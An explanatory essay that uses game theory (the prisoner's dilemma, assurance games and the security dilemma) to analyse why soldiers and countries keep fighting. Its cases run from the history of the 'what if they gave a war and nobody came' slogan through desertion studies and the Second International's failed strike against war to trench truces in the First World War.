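# Why people cannot simply stop: collective action, harmful competitions and "what if they gave a war and nobody came?"

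## What does "what if they gave a war and nobody came?" ask?

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Fishing fleets deplete the fish stocks they depend on, rival firms pay for advertising that mostly cancels out, and countries arm against neighbours who then arm in reply. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers on artificial intelligence use the same ideas, partly to explain why companies race to build systems that the companies themselves worry about. War is a much older example. It cannot continue without people to take part, and people keep taking part even though many of them would rather be at home.

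"What if they gave a war and nobody came?" was an antiwar slogan of the 1960s. People mostly use it as a joke or a reproach, but it is also a real question, and the answer depends a good deal on who stays away.

### Where the line comes from

The line began as a child's remark in Carl Sandburg's *The People, Yes* (1936), a book-length poem about ordinary Americans and the way they talk. A little girl sees her first parade of troops and asks what soldiers are. She is told that they are for war, and that each tries to kill as many of the other side as he can. She thinks about this and says, "Sometime they'll give a war and nobody will come." The joke depends on the word "give," which people use for parties, and a child knows that a party can fail because nobody comes.

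Sandburg was not a pacifist. He volunteered for the Spanish-American War, and in 1917 he left the Socialist Party because it opposed American entry into the First World War. But in the lines just before the girl's remark, he writes that the cost of the first world war "was laid on the people" and wonders what a second and a third will cost them. The music-history site Zero to 180 reprints these lines in *What If They Gave A War And No One Came?*

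Hardly anyone noticed the line for twenty-five years. Then in 1961 James R. Newman, an editor of Scientific American, misquoted it from memory in a letter to the Washington Post as "Suppose they gave a war and no one came?" He seems to have remembered a different scene too. A German collection of quotations reproduces a passage from his 1962 book *The Rule of Folly* under the heading *Carl Sandburg*. In that passage there is no parade, and the girl, perhaps Sandburg's granddaughter, speaks after hearing him describe a Civil War battle. Sandburg's girl predicts that the day will come, whereas Newman asks his readers to suppose it, which invites them to work out what would follow.

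Charlotte Keyes, a writer and peace activist, saw Newman's letter and filed it away. In October 1966 she used his wording as the title of an article in the magazine McCall's. Her sons, Keyes and Keyes, write in *Charlotte Keyes (1914-1980)* that the title soon appeared on a bumper sticker, which the newsreader David Brinkley held up on NBC, and that the phrase then spread widely. The Monkees put it in a song in 1968, and a Hollywood comedy used it as its title in 1970.

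The article is about Charlotte Keyes's son Gene. By the time she wrote it, he had been to prison four times, most recently under a three-year sentence for refusing induction into the armed forces. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, retells the story in *Suppose They Gave a War and Nobody Came* (2017). Gene left Harvard to join a group that campaigned against submarines carrying nuclear missiles. One Christmas Eve he stood outside his local draft board's office from noon until midnight, then lit a candle with his burning draft card. About twenty-five people had gathered by then, including reporters. His parents had urged moderation, but Charlotte Keyes wrote that they eventually stopped arguing and supported him.

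In West Germany the line became "Stell dir vor, es ist Krieg und keiner geht hin" (imagine there is a war and nobody goes), and by 1981 the peace movement was using it against NATO's plan to station new nuclear missiles in Europe. Many Germans mistakenly credit it to the playwright Bertolt Brecht. The staff of the Akademie der Künste's *Bertolt Brecht Archive* list the question of where he wrote it among their frequent questions, and their answer is "Nowhere." According to the web magazine Alaturka's *Imagine it's war time and nobody goes*, corrections printed in 1983, 1991 and 2002 had little effect, and the language critic Wolf Schneider cited the sentence as an example of Brecht's chiselled simplicity.

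A longer version of the text falsely attributed to Brecht, which circulates in German and English, adds an answer to the question, "then the war will come to you", followed by verses warning that whoever stays at home and lets others fight for his cause will share in the defeat. *What if They Fought a War and Nobody Came?* (Harnisch, 2012) presents all of it as one Brecht poem from the 1930s protesting the Vietnam War, although that war began long after the 1930s and Brecht died in 1956. Only the verses are Brecht's. They come from *The Koloman Wallisch Cantata*, a work of about 1934 named after an Austrian socialist whom the government hanged after a failed workers' rising. Somebody later added Sandburg's line and the sentence about the war coming to you above them. Brecht was writing about workers who sat out a fight for their own cause, and the combined poem makes it easy to miss that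 a conscript wondering whether to report for duty is in a different position.

### One person, one side, everyone

People who repeat the slogan can mean quite different things by it.

People who ask this question may be thinking of someone like Gene Keyes, who refused to join the army. He lost years of his freedom, and the army went to Vietnam without him. His refusal had no measurable effect on the war. He may well have been right to refuse, but the question is about what would happen if everyone did.

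The rejoinder has some force if only one side stays away. Keyes's parents had both been peace activists before the Second World War, but when it came, Charlotte Keyes wrote, "we regretfully felt that Hitlerism had to be fought with violence." If nobody had come on the Allied side, the result would not have been the peace that the little girl foresaw. What happens to a side that does not fight depends on what the other side wants from it and on what the people who stay at home do next.

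The girl predicts that everyone, on all sides, will stay away. The German writer Erich Kästner's poem *Fantasie von Übermorgen* ("Fantasy of the Day After Tomorrow"), which Käßmann and Wecker date to 1929 in their anthology of pacifist texts, describes one way this could happen. When the next war begins, the women say no and lock their brothers, sons and husbands indoors. Then, in every country, they march to the houses of the bankers, industrialists, ministers and generals who ordered the war and spank them. There is a lot of shouting, but the war does not happen, and in the last lines the men stare out of the window and will not look at the women. Kästner's solution is funny, but it also shows fairly exactly what a solution would need. The women act in every country at once and lock the men in, so no man has to wonder whether the men across the border are staying home too.

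If everyone stays away there is no war, but that is true by definition and doesn't explain how everyone comes to be absent at the same moment. Leaving alone means that one participant withdraws while the rest continue, and leaving together means that all of them, or enough of them, withdraw at once. The same act can be both, depending on whom one counts as a participant. If every soldier in one army walks home, they leave together when the participants are soldiers, but their country leaves alone when the participants are countries.

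### The terms

In game theory, players are the people or groups who make the choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. It includes everything the player cares about, which can mean shame, loyalty and the fate of friends as well as safety and money. The theory doesn't have to assume that players are selfish, though critics sometimes object that it does. A player who cares about strangers has different payoffs from one who doesn't. Payoffs are hard to determine in real cases, and much of the disagreement about wars and races is about what they are.

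A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no one gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than another outcome available to the same players, in which case economists call it Pareto-inferior.

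An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser does not bear. Sandburg's line about the toll of war describes an externality, since the minister who orders an attack seldom carries it out. This also limits the argument. If Kästner's bankers and generals do profit from the war, then it is not worse for everyone, and the claim must be narrowed to all the people who come.

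Free riding is enjoying a benefit that others produce without helping to produce it. Brecht's man at home is a free rider, or hopes to be, because others are fighting for his cause. But people can also free ride on those who refuse to fight. If draft refusers like Gene Keyes had ended the draft, every young man in America would have gained, including those who never risked jail. Whether staying at home counts as shirking or as doing one's share depends on what the group is trying to achieve. Brecht's workers needed people to turn up, while the girl's soldiers, taking both armies together, needed people to stay at home, so the slogan and the rejoinder can both sound right.

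### Two games

In this game, two countries, A and B, each act as a single player and choose once whether to stay at home or fight, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stays at home | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at home | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fights | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B stays at home. A gets 3 by staying at home as well and 4 by attacking a neighbour who does not resist, so A does better to fight. Suppose instead that B fights. A gets 0 by staying at home and 1 by fighting back, so again A does better to fight. B's position is the same. Both fight, both get 1, and both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the harmful choice pays best for each player whatever the others do, though all lose if all make it. (The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor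 offers each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other.)

The externality is the loss of 3 that each country's decision to fight imposes on the other. Starting from peace, a country that decides to fight goes from 3 to 4, and its neighbour falls from 3 to 0. When the neighbour then fights too, it goes from 0 to 1, and the first country falls from 4 to 1. Each country gains 1 from its own decision and loses 3 from the other's, so both end up 2 worse off than in peace.

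Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but attacking a country that stays at home is worth only 2, perhaps because occupation is expensive or because trading with a neighbour is worth more than plundering it.

| Assurance game | B stays at home | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at home | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fights | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B fights, A still does better to fight, scoring 1 rather than 0. But if B stays at home, A now does better to stay at home too, scoring 3 rather than 2. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is each player's best choice if enough others show restraint. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries stay at home and one in which both fight.

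In the prisoner's dilemma, fighting is your best choice even if your neighbour is certain to stay at home, whereas in the assurance game it is best only if your neighbour might fight.

Trust affects A's best choice in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will stay at home. In either game, A can expect 3*p* from staying at home. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from fighting, which is 1 more than from staying at home, whatever *p* is. In the assurance game, A can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from fighting, so staying at home is better if A thinks B is more likely than not to do the same (*p* above one half).

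The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs, and it can be much higher. Suppose that staying at home while the neighbour attacks is a catastrophe, worth −8 instead of 0, and the rest of the assurance game is unchanged. Staying at home then brings 3*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which beats fighting only if *p* is above nine tenths. Both countries still like peace best and would keep it if they were sure of each other. But they will now fight even if each thinks the other is 80% likely to stay at home, which most people would call a fair degree of trust.

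These tables leave out a lot. Real countries deal with each other repeatedly, watch each other, and are not single players. Neither table represents individuals like Gene Keyes, because one absent soldier does not change his country's choice.

In both games, mutual fighting (the bottom right-hand cell) is a Nash equilibrium, and it is worse for each country than mutual peace. An observer who sees only that two countries are at war therefore cannot tell which game they are in. The war also does not show that they hate each other or have misunderstood their position. Each government may know that both would be better off at peace, and may know that the other knows it. But if either stops fighting alone, its payoff falls from 1 to 0, so both keep fighting.

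## Why does a soldier who would rather stay at home still fight?

A country can fight only if thousands of people do what their officers tell them, and each of those people has a life to lose. The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of War* (1984), observes that players of war games expect their pieces to go where they move them, but real soldiers often don't go where they are ordered. A general and a front-line soldier both want to win, and both would like the two of them to survive. But the soldier's survival matters much more to the soldier than to the general, so the general can be right to give an order and the soldier right to ignore it, each judging by his own aims.

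### The spearmen

Friedman imagines a line of foot soldiers with long spears facing a charge by horsemen. Each man can stand or run. If they all stand, they have a good chance of stopping the charge, and most of them will live. If they all run, the line collapses and the horsemen kill most of them. It seems that a man who wants to live should stand.

But no single spearman decides what they all do. In a large army, one man leaving weakens the line only slightly, so he has to take what the others do as given. If he runs while the others stand and win, some of them will die but he won't. If they stand and lose, they will slow the horsemen down while he gets away. If the others run, he will certainly die if he stays to fight, but has some chance if he runs too. Running is safer in every case. Every man in the line can work this out, so they all run and most of them die.

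Friedman gives no figures, but some invented ones make the structure easier to see.

| One man's risk of death | The others stand | The others run |
|---|---|---|
| He stands | 5% | 100% |
| He runs | 1% | 60% |

Running lowers a man's risk of death by 4 percentage points if the others stand and by 40 if they run, so he should run whatever he expects them to do. But when everyone runs, each man's risk is 60% instead of 5%. In an army of 1,000, that means 600 deaths instead of 50. The extra 550 deaths come from 1,000 decisions to run, so each decision adds about half a death on average, even though it makes the man who runs safer.

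This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. They are all on the same side, so the harmful choice is to run, not to fight as it was in the games between countries. Friedman compares the spearmen to Los Angeles drivers who enter a crowded junction as the light turns yellow and end up blocking the cross traffic. Each driver gains a little time by driving aggressively, but they all get home later than if nobody did.

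Geoffrey Brennan and Gordon Tullock had applied the same reasoning to armies two years earlier, in "An Economic Theory of Military Tactics" (1982). The economic historian Mark Harrison, in *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict* (2013), summarises their conclusion that a soldier's best choice is always to desert unless something else enters his calculation. Officers therefore have to give him a reason to stay.

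### Why armies hold and then break

One way to keep soldiers from running is to hang deserters after the battle. Friedman points out that an army in flight is unlikely to have time to hang anyone. Suppose, then, that punishment adds 10 percentage points to a deserter's risk of death, but only if the line holds.

| One man's risk of death, with punishment | The others stand | The others run |
|---|---|---|
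| He stands | 5% | 100% |
| He runs | 11% | 60% |

He should now stand if the others stand, since 5% is better than 11%, but he should still run if they run. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which the whole line stands and another in which the whole line runs. Even a punishment of just over 4 points would be enough, because running saved him only 4 points while the line held.

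The soldier's choice now depends on how likely he thinks the others are to stand. If he judges that probability to be *q*, his risk is 100 − 95*q* per cent if he stands and 60 − 49*q* per cent if he runs, so standing is safer only if *q* is above 40/46, or about 87%. He stays if he is 90% sure of his comrades and runs if he is 85% sure, even though his courage and the enemy's strength are the same in both cases.

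A real line can also lose a few men at a time, and the others see them go. Harrison describes how each man who drops out leaves his neighbours more exposed, which gives them less reason to stay. If they are all watching each other and wondering whether to run, an orderly line can very quickly become a fleeing crowd. Someone who saw it holding firm an hour earlier would have had little warning.

Under harsher punishment, a soldier needs less confidence that the line will hold before staying is his better choice, but he still needs some. Even if officers were certain to hang every runner whenever the line held, a man who gave it less than about a 30% chance of holding would do better to run. This is one reason a commander's reputation matters so much. Friedman argues that soldiers who have won several battles under the same general expect to win the next one, so they stay in line, and they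 win because they stay. He cites the French military theorist Ardant du Picq, who thought that charging columns hardly ever crash into defending lines. Either the men in the column decide that the line won't run, and stop, or the men in the line decide that the column won't stop, and run. A general can therefore defeat a unit without destroying it, by giving its members good reason to run.

A promise among the spearmen to stand may be worth very little, according to an argument in *Collective action and game theory* (2018), a set of university lecture slides that discusses Friedman's essay. A man who intends to run also wants his comrades to stand, since in the table above their standing cuts his risk from 60% to 11%. He would make the promise whether he meant to stand or run, so the others learn nothing about his intentions from it.

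### Fear of one's own side

A commander can also burn the bridge behind his army. Soldiers who run in a rout then have no escape and are killed too, so the 60% in the table becomes 100%. On its own, this removes only the advantage of running in a rout. Combined with the 10-point punishment, it makes standing at least as safe as running in both columns, so a soldier has no reason to run, however little he trusts the others. The disadvantage, as Friedman says, is that if you lose the battle you all get killed.

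Friedman has a similar explanation for the red coats and rigid formations of the eighteenth-century British army, which American schoolbooks treat as stupidity. Officers could see at once if a man in a straight line began to run, and anyone who fled in a red coat had trouble hiding from the victors. This explanation is a conjecture, and Friedman admits he is no expert on the period.

Keeping soldiers in a straight line helps catch those who run, but longer-range guns let soldiers hide in a hole and fire vaguely towards the enemy, or not at all. Friedman reports that almost four-fifths of soldiers in combat do not fire, "according to one source." The claim comes from the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who made it famous in his book *Men Against Fire* (1947). Historians dispute it, chiefly because nobody has found records showing that Marshall systematically counted who fired. Friedman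 also says that men with the powerful Browning Automatic Rifle were the most likely to shoot, because they had more effect on whether the enemy overran their own position. This explanation fits his theory, but the evidence for it probably comes from Marshall too.

Commanders can also post a second line of soldiers to kill anyone in the first line who runs. Unlike hanging deserters after the battle, this doesn't depend on winning. Friedman objects that it ties up a large part of the army, and that the second line may run too unless a third stands behind it.

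*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) examines the Soviet army's "blocking companies" during the Second World War. Secret police officers commanded these units, which patrolled behind the front and detained or shot men who fled. Lyall and Zhukov compared the number of these officers in 1,048 divisions each month with the divisions' losses. When the number doubled, an average division had about two fewer men missing and about three more killed each month. The share of soldiers who won medals for bravery also fell.

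Two similar divisions at Leningrad in 1941 show the difference more clearly. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. In October, 3.7% of the 168th's recorded losses were prisoners and 33.9% were dead. In the 90th, 20.2% were prisoners and 18.9% were dead. The 168th's commander repeatedly ordered counterattacks without artillery support. The 90th's commanders preferred to stay on the defensive because they feared their men would use an advance to slip away.

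This complicates Friedman's example. His spearmen are safer if someone forces them all to stand, and they might sensibly vote for a law to hang deserters. Soviet discipline kept more men at the front, but more of them died. If a commander uses obedient soldiers for frontal assaults, they may be better off if he can't rely on them to obey.

The Soviet comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the secret police sent more officers to divisions where they expected trouble. Lyall and Zhukov allowed for lasting differences between divisions, but they could not allow for everything that changed from month to month. They also compared countries and found that, since 1939, those that used blocking units have won 27.8% of their wars, against 37.3% for those that did not. I would not read much into that gap on its own, since an army that is already losing has more reason to start shooting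 its own men.

Fear of the state can also begin long before the battle. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, linked the war records of 11.6 million Soviet soldiers to the number of political arrests near their birthplaces before the war. They compared men born within the same 25-kilometre square, assuming that the secret police chose victims more or less arbitrarily at that scale. Soldiers with 32 arrests near their birthplace, rather than none, were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be killed or wounded, against an average of about 21%. They were also 0.7 points less likely to win a medal for bravery and 0.4 points less likely to go missing, surrender, desert or face punishment, though the evidence for this last difference is weak. A second comparison, across regional borders where the level of arrests jumped, gave larger effects in the same directions.

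Rozenas and his co-authors conclude that terror made reluctant soldiers obey but made willing ones less inclined to go beyond their orders. Their measure of flight is rough because it includes missing soldiers, some of whom had died fighting. They also could not rule out that officers treated men from heavily repressed places differently, although they found no sign that these men went to more dangerous units.

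### Loyalty to the men alongside

A commander can also influence what soldiers care about besides their own survival. A love of glory would be enough to make them fight, but Friedman doubts it is common, even among people famous for it. He retells a story from the Icelandic *Njal's Saga* about a banner that brought victory to the army and death to whoever carried it. Two men died carrying it, a third refused, and the earl had to carry it himself. He died too, nobody would pick it up after him, and his side lost.

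Loyalty to particular people seems to be more dependable. The Sacred Band of Thebes reportedly consisted of pairs of lovers, and no man would run while his lover was watching. They never ran, and they all died fighting the army of Philip of Macedon.

The American Civil War offers better evidence, because formal punishment there was weak. About 200,000 men deserted from the Union army. The army caught 80,000 of them and executed 147, fewer than one deserter in a thousand. More than one in five of the white soldiers died during the war, mostly of disease. If soldiers had cared only about staying alive, most would have deserted, but more than 90% did not.

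Costa and Kahn (2001), in *Cowards and Heroes*, used the records of 31,854 white enlisted men in 303 Union infantry companies to estimate how the risk of desertion varied with a man's background, his company, his likely politics and the progress of the war. A company had about 100 men, usually from the same area, who wrote home about who had behaved well and who had not. The average probability of desertion in the model is 9.4%. It falls to 1.6% if every company consists of men of the same age, occupation and birthplace, but only to 5.4% if every man has the characteristics they associated with commitment to the cause (a volunteer who joined in 1861, from a strongly pro-Lincoln county).

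The 1.6% is an extrapolation, since no real company was that uniform. Nor did anyone assign men to companies at random. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by fear of execution. Men also deserted more when the Union was losing and when more of their own company had already deserted, as we would expect if each man was watching the others. Costa and Kahn are cautious about the effect of other men's desertion, because bad conditions could have led all of the men to desert at the same time.

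### Getting people to the front

People can also free ride by never reaching the battlefield. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *A Nation of Cowards* (2011) that most do so even in a popular war. In the first three months after Pearl Harbor, at most 140,000 Americans a month entered the armed forces. The country had 17.4 million men aged 15 to 29, so at most about 2.4% of them joined.

A reader's comment on the article objects that the forces could not take everyone who volunteered and turned some away. Caplan's 17.4 million also includes boys of 15, and since the draft was already running, a man could wait for his call-up without meaning to avoid serving. Over the whole war, about ten million of the sixteen million Americans who served were conscripts, but in December 1942 President Roosevelt stopped most men of military age from volunteering so that the government could decide who went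 where. These totals show that the United States did not rely on volunteers, but they don't show how many it could have had.

Conscription gets people into uniform but does not make them stay. In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and another two million people were wanted for avoiding service, according to RNZ's *Ukraine reveals 200,000 soldiers gone AWOL and 2 million dodging draft* (2026). *Army at a crossroads* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, put Ukraine's forces at no more than 1,050,000, of whom at most 300,000 were at the front. The Prosecutor General's Office opened 235,646 criminal cases for absence without leave and 53,954 for desertion between January 2022 and September 2025, according to the Kyiv Post. These cumulative totals include people who later went back.

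Absence on this scale might have broken an army if it had happened in one week on one stretch of front. Because it was spread over years and many units, it did not. Some units have also reversed it. *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that the brigade had up to 380 cases a month when its present commander took over in spring 2026. The 125th Brigade says in *We were told brigade couldn't be saved* (Mukhina, 2026) that 1,500 absent soldiers came back in the year after it changed commanders. Both accounts come from the brigades, which naturally credit their new leaders, but they suggest that many of the absent were willing to serve under officers they trusted.

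### Two armies that hold

The horsemen who charge Friedman's spearmen also have a collective action problem, because each would be safer hanging back while the others rode onto the spears. If discipline fails in one army, the battle ends in a rout, and if it fails in both, there is no battle. A long and bloody fight happens only when both armies have persuaded or forced their men to stand. The 5% risk in the table is much lower than 60%, but the spearmen would face no risk from battle if neither army had come.

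Cooperation within each side therefore makes a disastrous war between them possible. Harrison thinks this explains much of what was new about modern war. Large armies often used to fall apart after one shock, as the Persians did at Marathon. Modern states learned to hold mass armies together through enormous defeats, such as the German retreat from Stalingrad, so wars went on until one side ran out of men and weapons. He reckons both world wars would have ended within months if every great army had disintegrated as the French army did in 1940. But an early end can be very bad for the side that gives way, as it was for France.

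If the soldiers on both sides would be better off at home, they might organise and refuse together. Tullock explained why this is difficult in "The Paradox of Revolution" (1971). When a revolution succeeds, everyone gets the better government, including people who stayed indoors. One person among millions hardly changes the chance of success by joining, so the prospect of a better government gives that person little reason to join. If the revolution fails, the people who joined face the penalties. Tullock concluded that people mostly take part for private reasons, such as the hope of a position in the new government.

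A mutiny to end a war has the same problem. Suppose that each of 100,000 soldiers faces a 20% risk of death if the war continues, and that each additional mutineer raises the chance of ending it by one in 100,000. Joining then lowers a soldier's own risk of death by 0.0002 percentage points. But if the mutiny has a 50% chance of failing, and officers would shoot 1% of the mutineers if it failed, joining also raises his risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is 2,500 times the reduction. Even a soldier who badly wants the mutiny to succeed would then be safer leaving it to others.

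These numbers are based on the assumption that the danger of joining stays the same however many people join, and it probably doesn't. Officers can shoot ten mutineers more easily than ten thousand, and Harrison notes that it is also dangerous to be a hated tyrant's last supporter. Once enough men have refused, the safest choice may be to refuse as well. It is hard to get that many men to refuse, but the loyalty and trust that keep soldiers fighting can also help them leave together. Costa and Kahn mention a study by Peter Bearman of Civil War soldiers from North Carolina, which found more desertion in units whose men came from the same place.

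## What happens when only one side refuses to fight?

Even if the soldiers in one army manage to refuse together, the other army may still attack. The socialists of the Second International, a federation of workers' parties from many countries formed in Paris in 1889, worried about this for twenty-five years. Their voters would serve as soldiers in any European war, and some socialists hoped that these men could all refuse at once.

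### The strike against war

The Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis had the most definite plan. He set it out in an 1893 speech to a soldiers' union, later published as a pamphlet, *What does the refusal of military service mean?* (Domela Nieuwenhuis, 1918). Young men would still do their training, since knowing how to shoot might be useful. But when the order to mobilise came, the trained men living at home, who make up most of a conscript army, would stay there, and the railway workers would go on strike. If ten men in every village refused, the local police would be powerless, and the Dutch prisons were already so full that 2,200 people could not serve their sentences. He accepted that the government might shoot some of the refusers and that this could start a civil war, which he thought much better than a war between nations. The aim was to prevent mobilisation on both sides.

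The International rejected his motion by a large majority at its Zürich congress that year. Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian exile, objected that a military strike would disarm the civilised countries and abandon western Europe to Russia. The French Marxist Jules Guesde made a similar argument in July 1914. He argued that a strike would be most complete in the country with the best organised workers, so that country would lose the war, and he called this "high treason against socialism."

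The proposal came back at Stuttgart in August 1907. Gustave Hervé, a French antimilitarist, wanted workers to answer any war with a general strike and a revolt. In his *Motion on militarism and war*, Guesde (1907) replied that talk of desertion would drive away recruits to socialism, and that socialists should refuse to vote money for the army until they could abolish capitalism, and war with it. August Bebel, who led the world's largest socialist party, the German Social Democrats (SPD), said that Hervé's doctrine endangered peace, according to The Spectator's *The International Socialist Congress at Stuttgart, which concluded its meetings* (1907). The magazine does not explain why he thought so, but a general has more reason to attack if he expects the enemy's reservists to desert.

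The Stuttgart congress agreed unanimously that workers should prevent war "by whatever means seem to them most effective." Joll (2015), in *The Second International 1889 1914*, first published in 1955, observes that this resolution offered something to everybody without binding anyone. Hervé was so pleased with it that he jumped on a table and held up both hands. In 1910 the International put off a new proposal for a general strike until its next regular congress. In November 1912, with war in the Balkans, 555 delegates from 23 parties held an emergency congress in Basel, marched to the cathedral, and repeated the Stuttgart resolution.

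On 16 July 1914 the French socialist party voted for a general strike against war, provided that workers organised it simultaneously in every country concerned. About ten days later Léon Jouhaux, who led the French trade unions, met his German counterpart, Karl Legien, in Brussels. He seems to have told Legien that the French would strike if the Germans did. They talked for five minutes without a common language, and Legien promised nothing. On 29 July the leaders of the International brought their next congress forward to 9 August, and some of the British complained that the Australians would not have time to get there. Two days later a nationalist shot Jean Jaurès, the French socialist leader who had worked hardest for joint action. On 4 August the socialists in the French and German parliaments voted for war credits, the money their governments needed to fight.

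### Would they have refused if they had trusted each other?

Herreros Vázquez, in *Confianza y cooperación* ("Trust and Cooperation"), argues that both parties may have sincerely wanted to refuse. In his model, each party votes without knowing how the other will vote, or whether the other is internationalist or secretly in favour of the war. An internationalist party gets *a* if both vote no, because a joint refusal might lead to joint strikes, and a lower value *b* otherwise. It also loses *c* from its government's retaliation if it votes no, or *r* for betraying its principles if it votes yes.

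Let *p* be the probability, as one party judges it, that the other is internationalist and will vote no. Voting no is then worth *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*) − *c*, and voting yes is worth *b* − *r*. The party should vote no only if *p* is greater than (*c* − *r*)/(*a* − *b*). Suppose that a joint refusal is worth 10 more than any other outcome, and that a party loses 8 to the government's revenge if it votes no and 2 to a bad conscience if it votes yes. The threshold is 60%. An internationalist party that was 55% sure the other would vote no would therefore vote for the war, as would a party that had wanted the war all along, so we cannot tell from the votes of 4 August which kind of party cast them.

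The SPD did try to find out what the French would do. It sent Hermann Müller, a member of its executive, who reached Paris on 1 August. Herreros Vázquez thinks Müller's visit could not have created much trust, because a party that wanted war would also have sent someone, so it could later say it had tried.

Joll's account of the meeting raises a more serious difficulty for the model. Müller said he thought his party would certainly not vote for the credits, but this was only his personal opinion, since the party had not decided. None of the French leaders considered voting against credits if Germany attacked France. They were worried about the German army, and the German socialists could not have stopped it by voting no, because they held only 110 of the 397 seats in parliament. The SPD was afraid of Russia. The Russian socialists did refuse to vote for their government's credits a few days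 later, and the two socialist deputies in Serbia voted against theirs, but the Russian army still marched. Even perfect trust between the parties would have made little difference unless they could also stop their own countries' armies.

The fear that only one country's workers would strike helped keep the International from ever preparing a strike in the years before 1914. It explains less about August 1914, because by the time of the votes both armies were mobilising and it was too late to prepare one.

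Fear of repression also mattered. On 30 July the SPD sent its president and its treasurer to Zürich in case the government banned the party. The French government had a list of agitators to arrest when war came, but decided not to use it. One French trade unionist, who recognised no fatherland, later admitted that he had reported for duty because he feared execution. But some German deputies were more afraid of their own voters. Joll quotes one who travelled to Berlin for the vote on war credits after reservists at the station had asked him not to be stingy with the money. He and a colleague concluded on the train that if the party refused, popular anger would sweep it away. When the SPD's deputies voted among themselves on 3 August, only 14 of the 92 present wanted to reject the credits, and they then gave way for the sake of unity.

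Mulholland (2015), in *'Marxists of Strict Observance'?*, argues that the socialists who supported the war were applying what they had always believed. Bebel had said in 1891 that his party would fight if Russia attacked, and in 1907 a French socialist congress voted by 251 to 23 that citizens had a duty to defend their country. Marcobelli (2018), in *Pre-war Socialist Pacifism*, likewise finds that French, German and Italian socialists tried to combine opposition to war with defence of the nation. A long-held belief in national defence fits this evidence better than a sudden conversion to nationalism, and it also explains how people could dislike the war and still support it. Philipp Scheidemann, who led the case for the war credits inside the SPD, later recalled that the vast majority of Germans had been against the war.

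### Both sides on the defensive

If every country fought only when attacked, there would be no wars. But in August 1914 the French socialists voted to resist Germany and the German socialists voted to resist Russia, and most of them seem to have sincerely believed they were defending their country.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. A step that makes one country safer can make its neighbour less safe, even if neither wants to attack. In 1914, Russia had reason to start assembling its army early because the process took a long time. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. German plans relied on beating France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation made Germany's position worse. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, then invaded Belgium and France, neither of which had attacked it.

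Historians still disagree about how much Germany's leaders acted out of fear and how much they wanted a war. But the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, certainly used the dilemma. Joll describes how he worked in the last days of the crisis to make Russia look like the attacker, mainly to convince the SPD. A pledge to fight only in self-defence does little to restrain a government that can choose what its citizens hear.

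Doing nothing can also be dangerous, because a neighbour may take advantage of it. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the problem is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when each country can tell whether the other is preparing to defend or to attack. The assurance game between two countries shows why the first condition helps. A country that expected an attack to be catastrophic, with a payoff of −8, needed to be 90% sure that its neighbour would stay at home before it did the same. Suppose strong defences raise the payoff from being attacked to 0.5. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour stays at home, restraint now brings 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and fighting still brings 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one third.

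### Quiet trenches

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in, and defence had become much easier than attack. In some places opposing soldiers stopped trying very hard to kill each other. The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied these arrangements in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all the British divisions that served there. He estimated that some form of truce held during about a third of the divisions' tours in the trenches.

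Many truces began with meals. Both sides brought up food at about the same time, and a unit that shelled the enemy's rations could expect to lose its own. Later, gunners might shell the same spot at the same hour every day so that everyone knew when to keep away. Snipers sometimes shot repeatedly at one mark on a wall to show the enemy that they could hit a man if they chose.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's evidence to analyze each stretch of front as a prisoner's dilemma, because weakening the opposing unit would help if a battle came, whatever that unit did today. But the same men faced each other for weeks, so they played the game again every day.

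The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma between countries show how repetition changes the best choice. Each unit gets 3 for a quiet day and 1 for a day when both shoot. If only one unit shoots, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let *w* be the probability that the same units will face each other for another day, and suppose that each stays quiet until the other shoots, then shoots back every day. Staying quiet brings an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Shooting brings 4 today and 1 on every later day, for an expected total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Staying quiet is better if *w* is above one third, and in most trenches it was far above that.

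These soldiers kept their weapons, so they had not refused to fight in the slogan's sense. The truces lasted because each side could retaliate if the other broke them.

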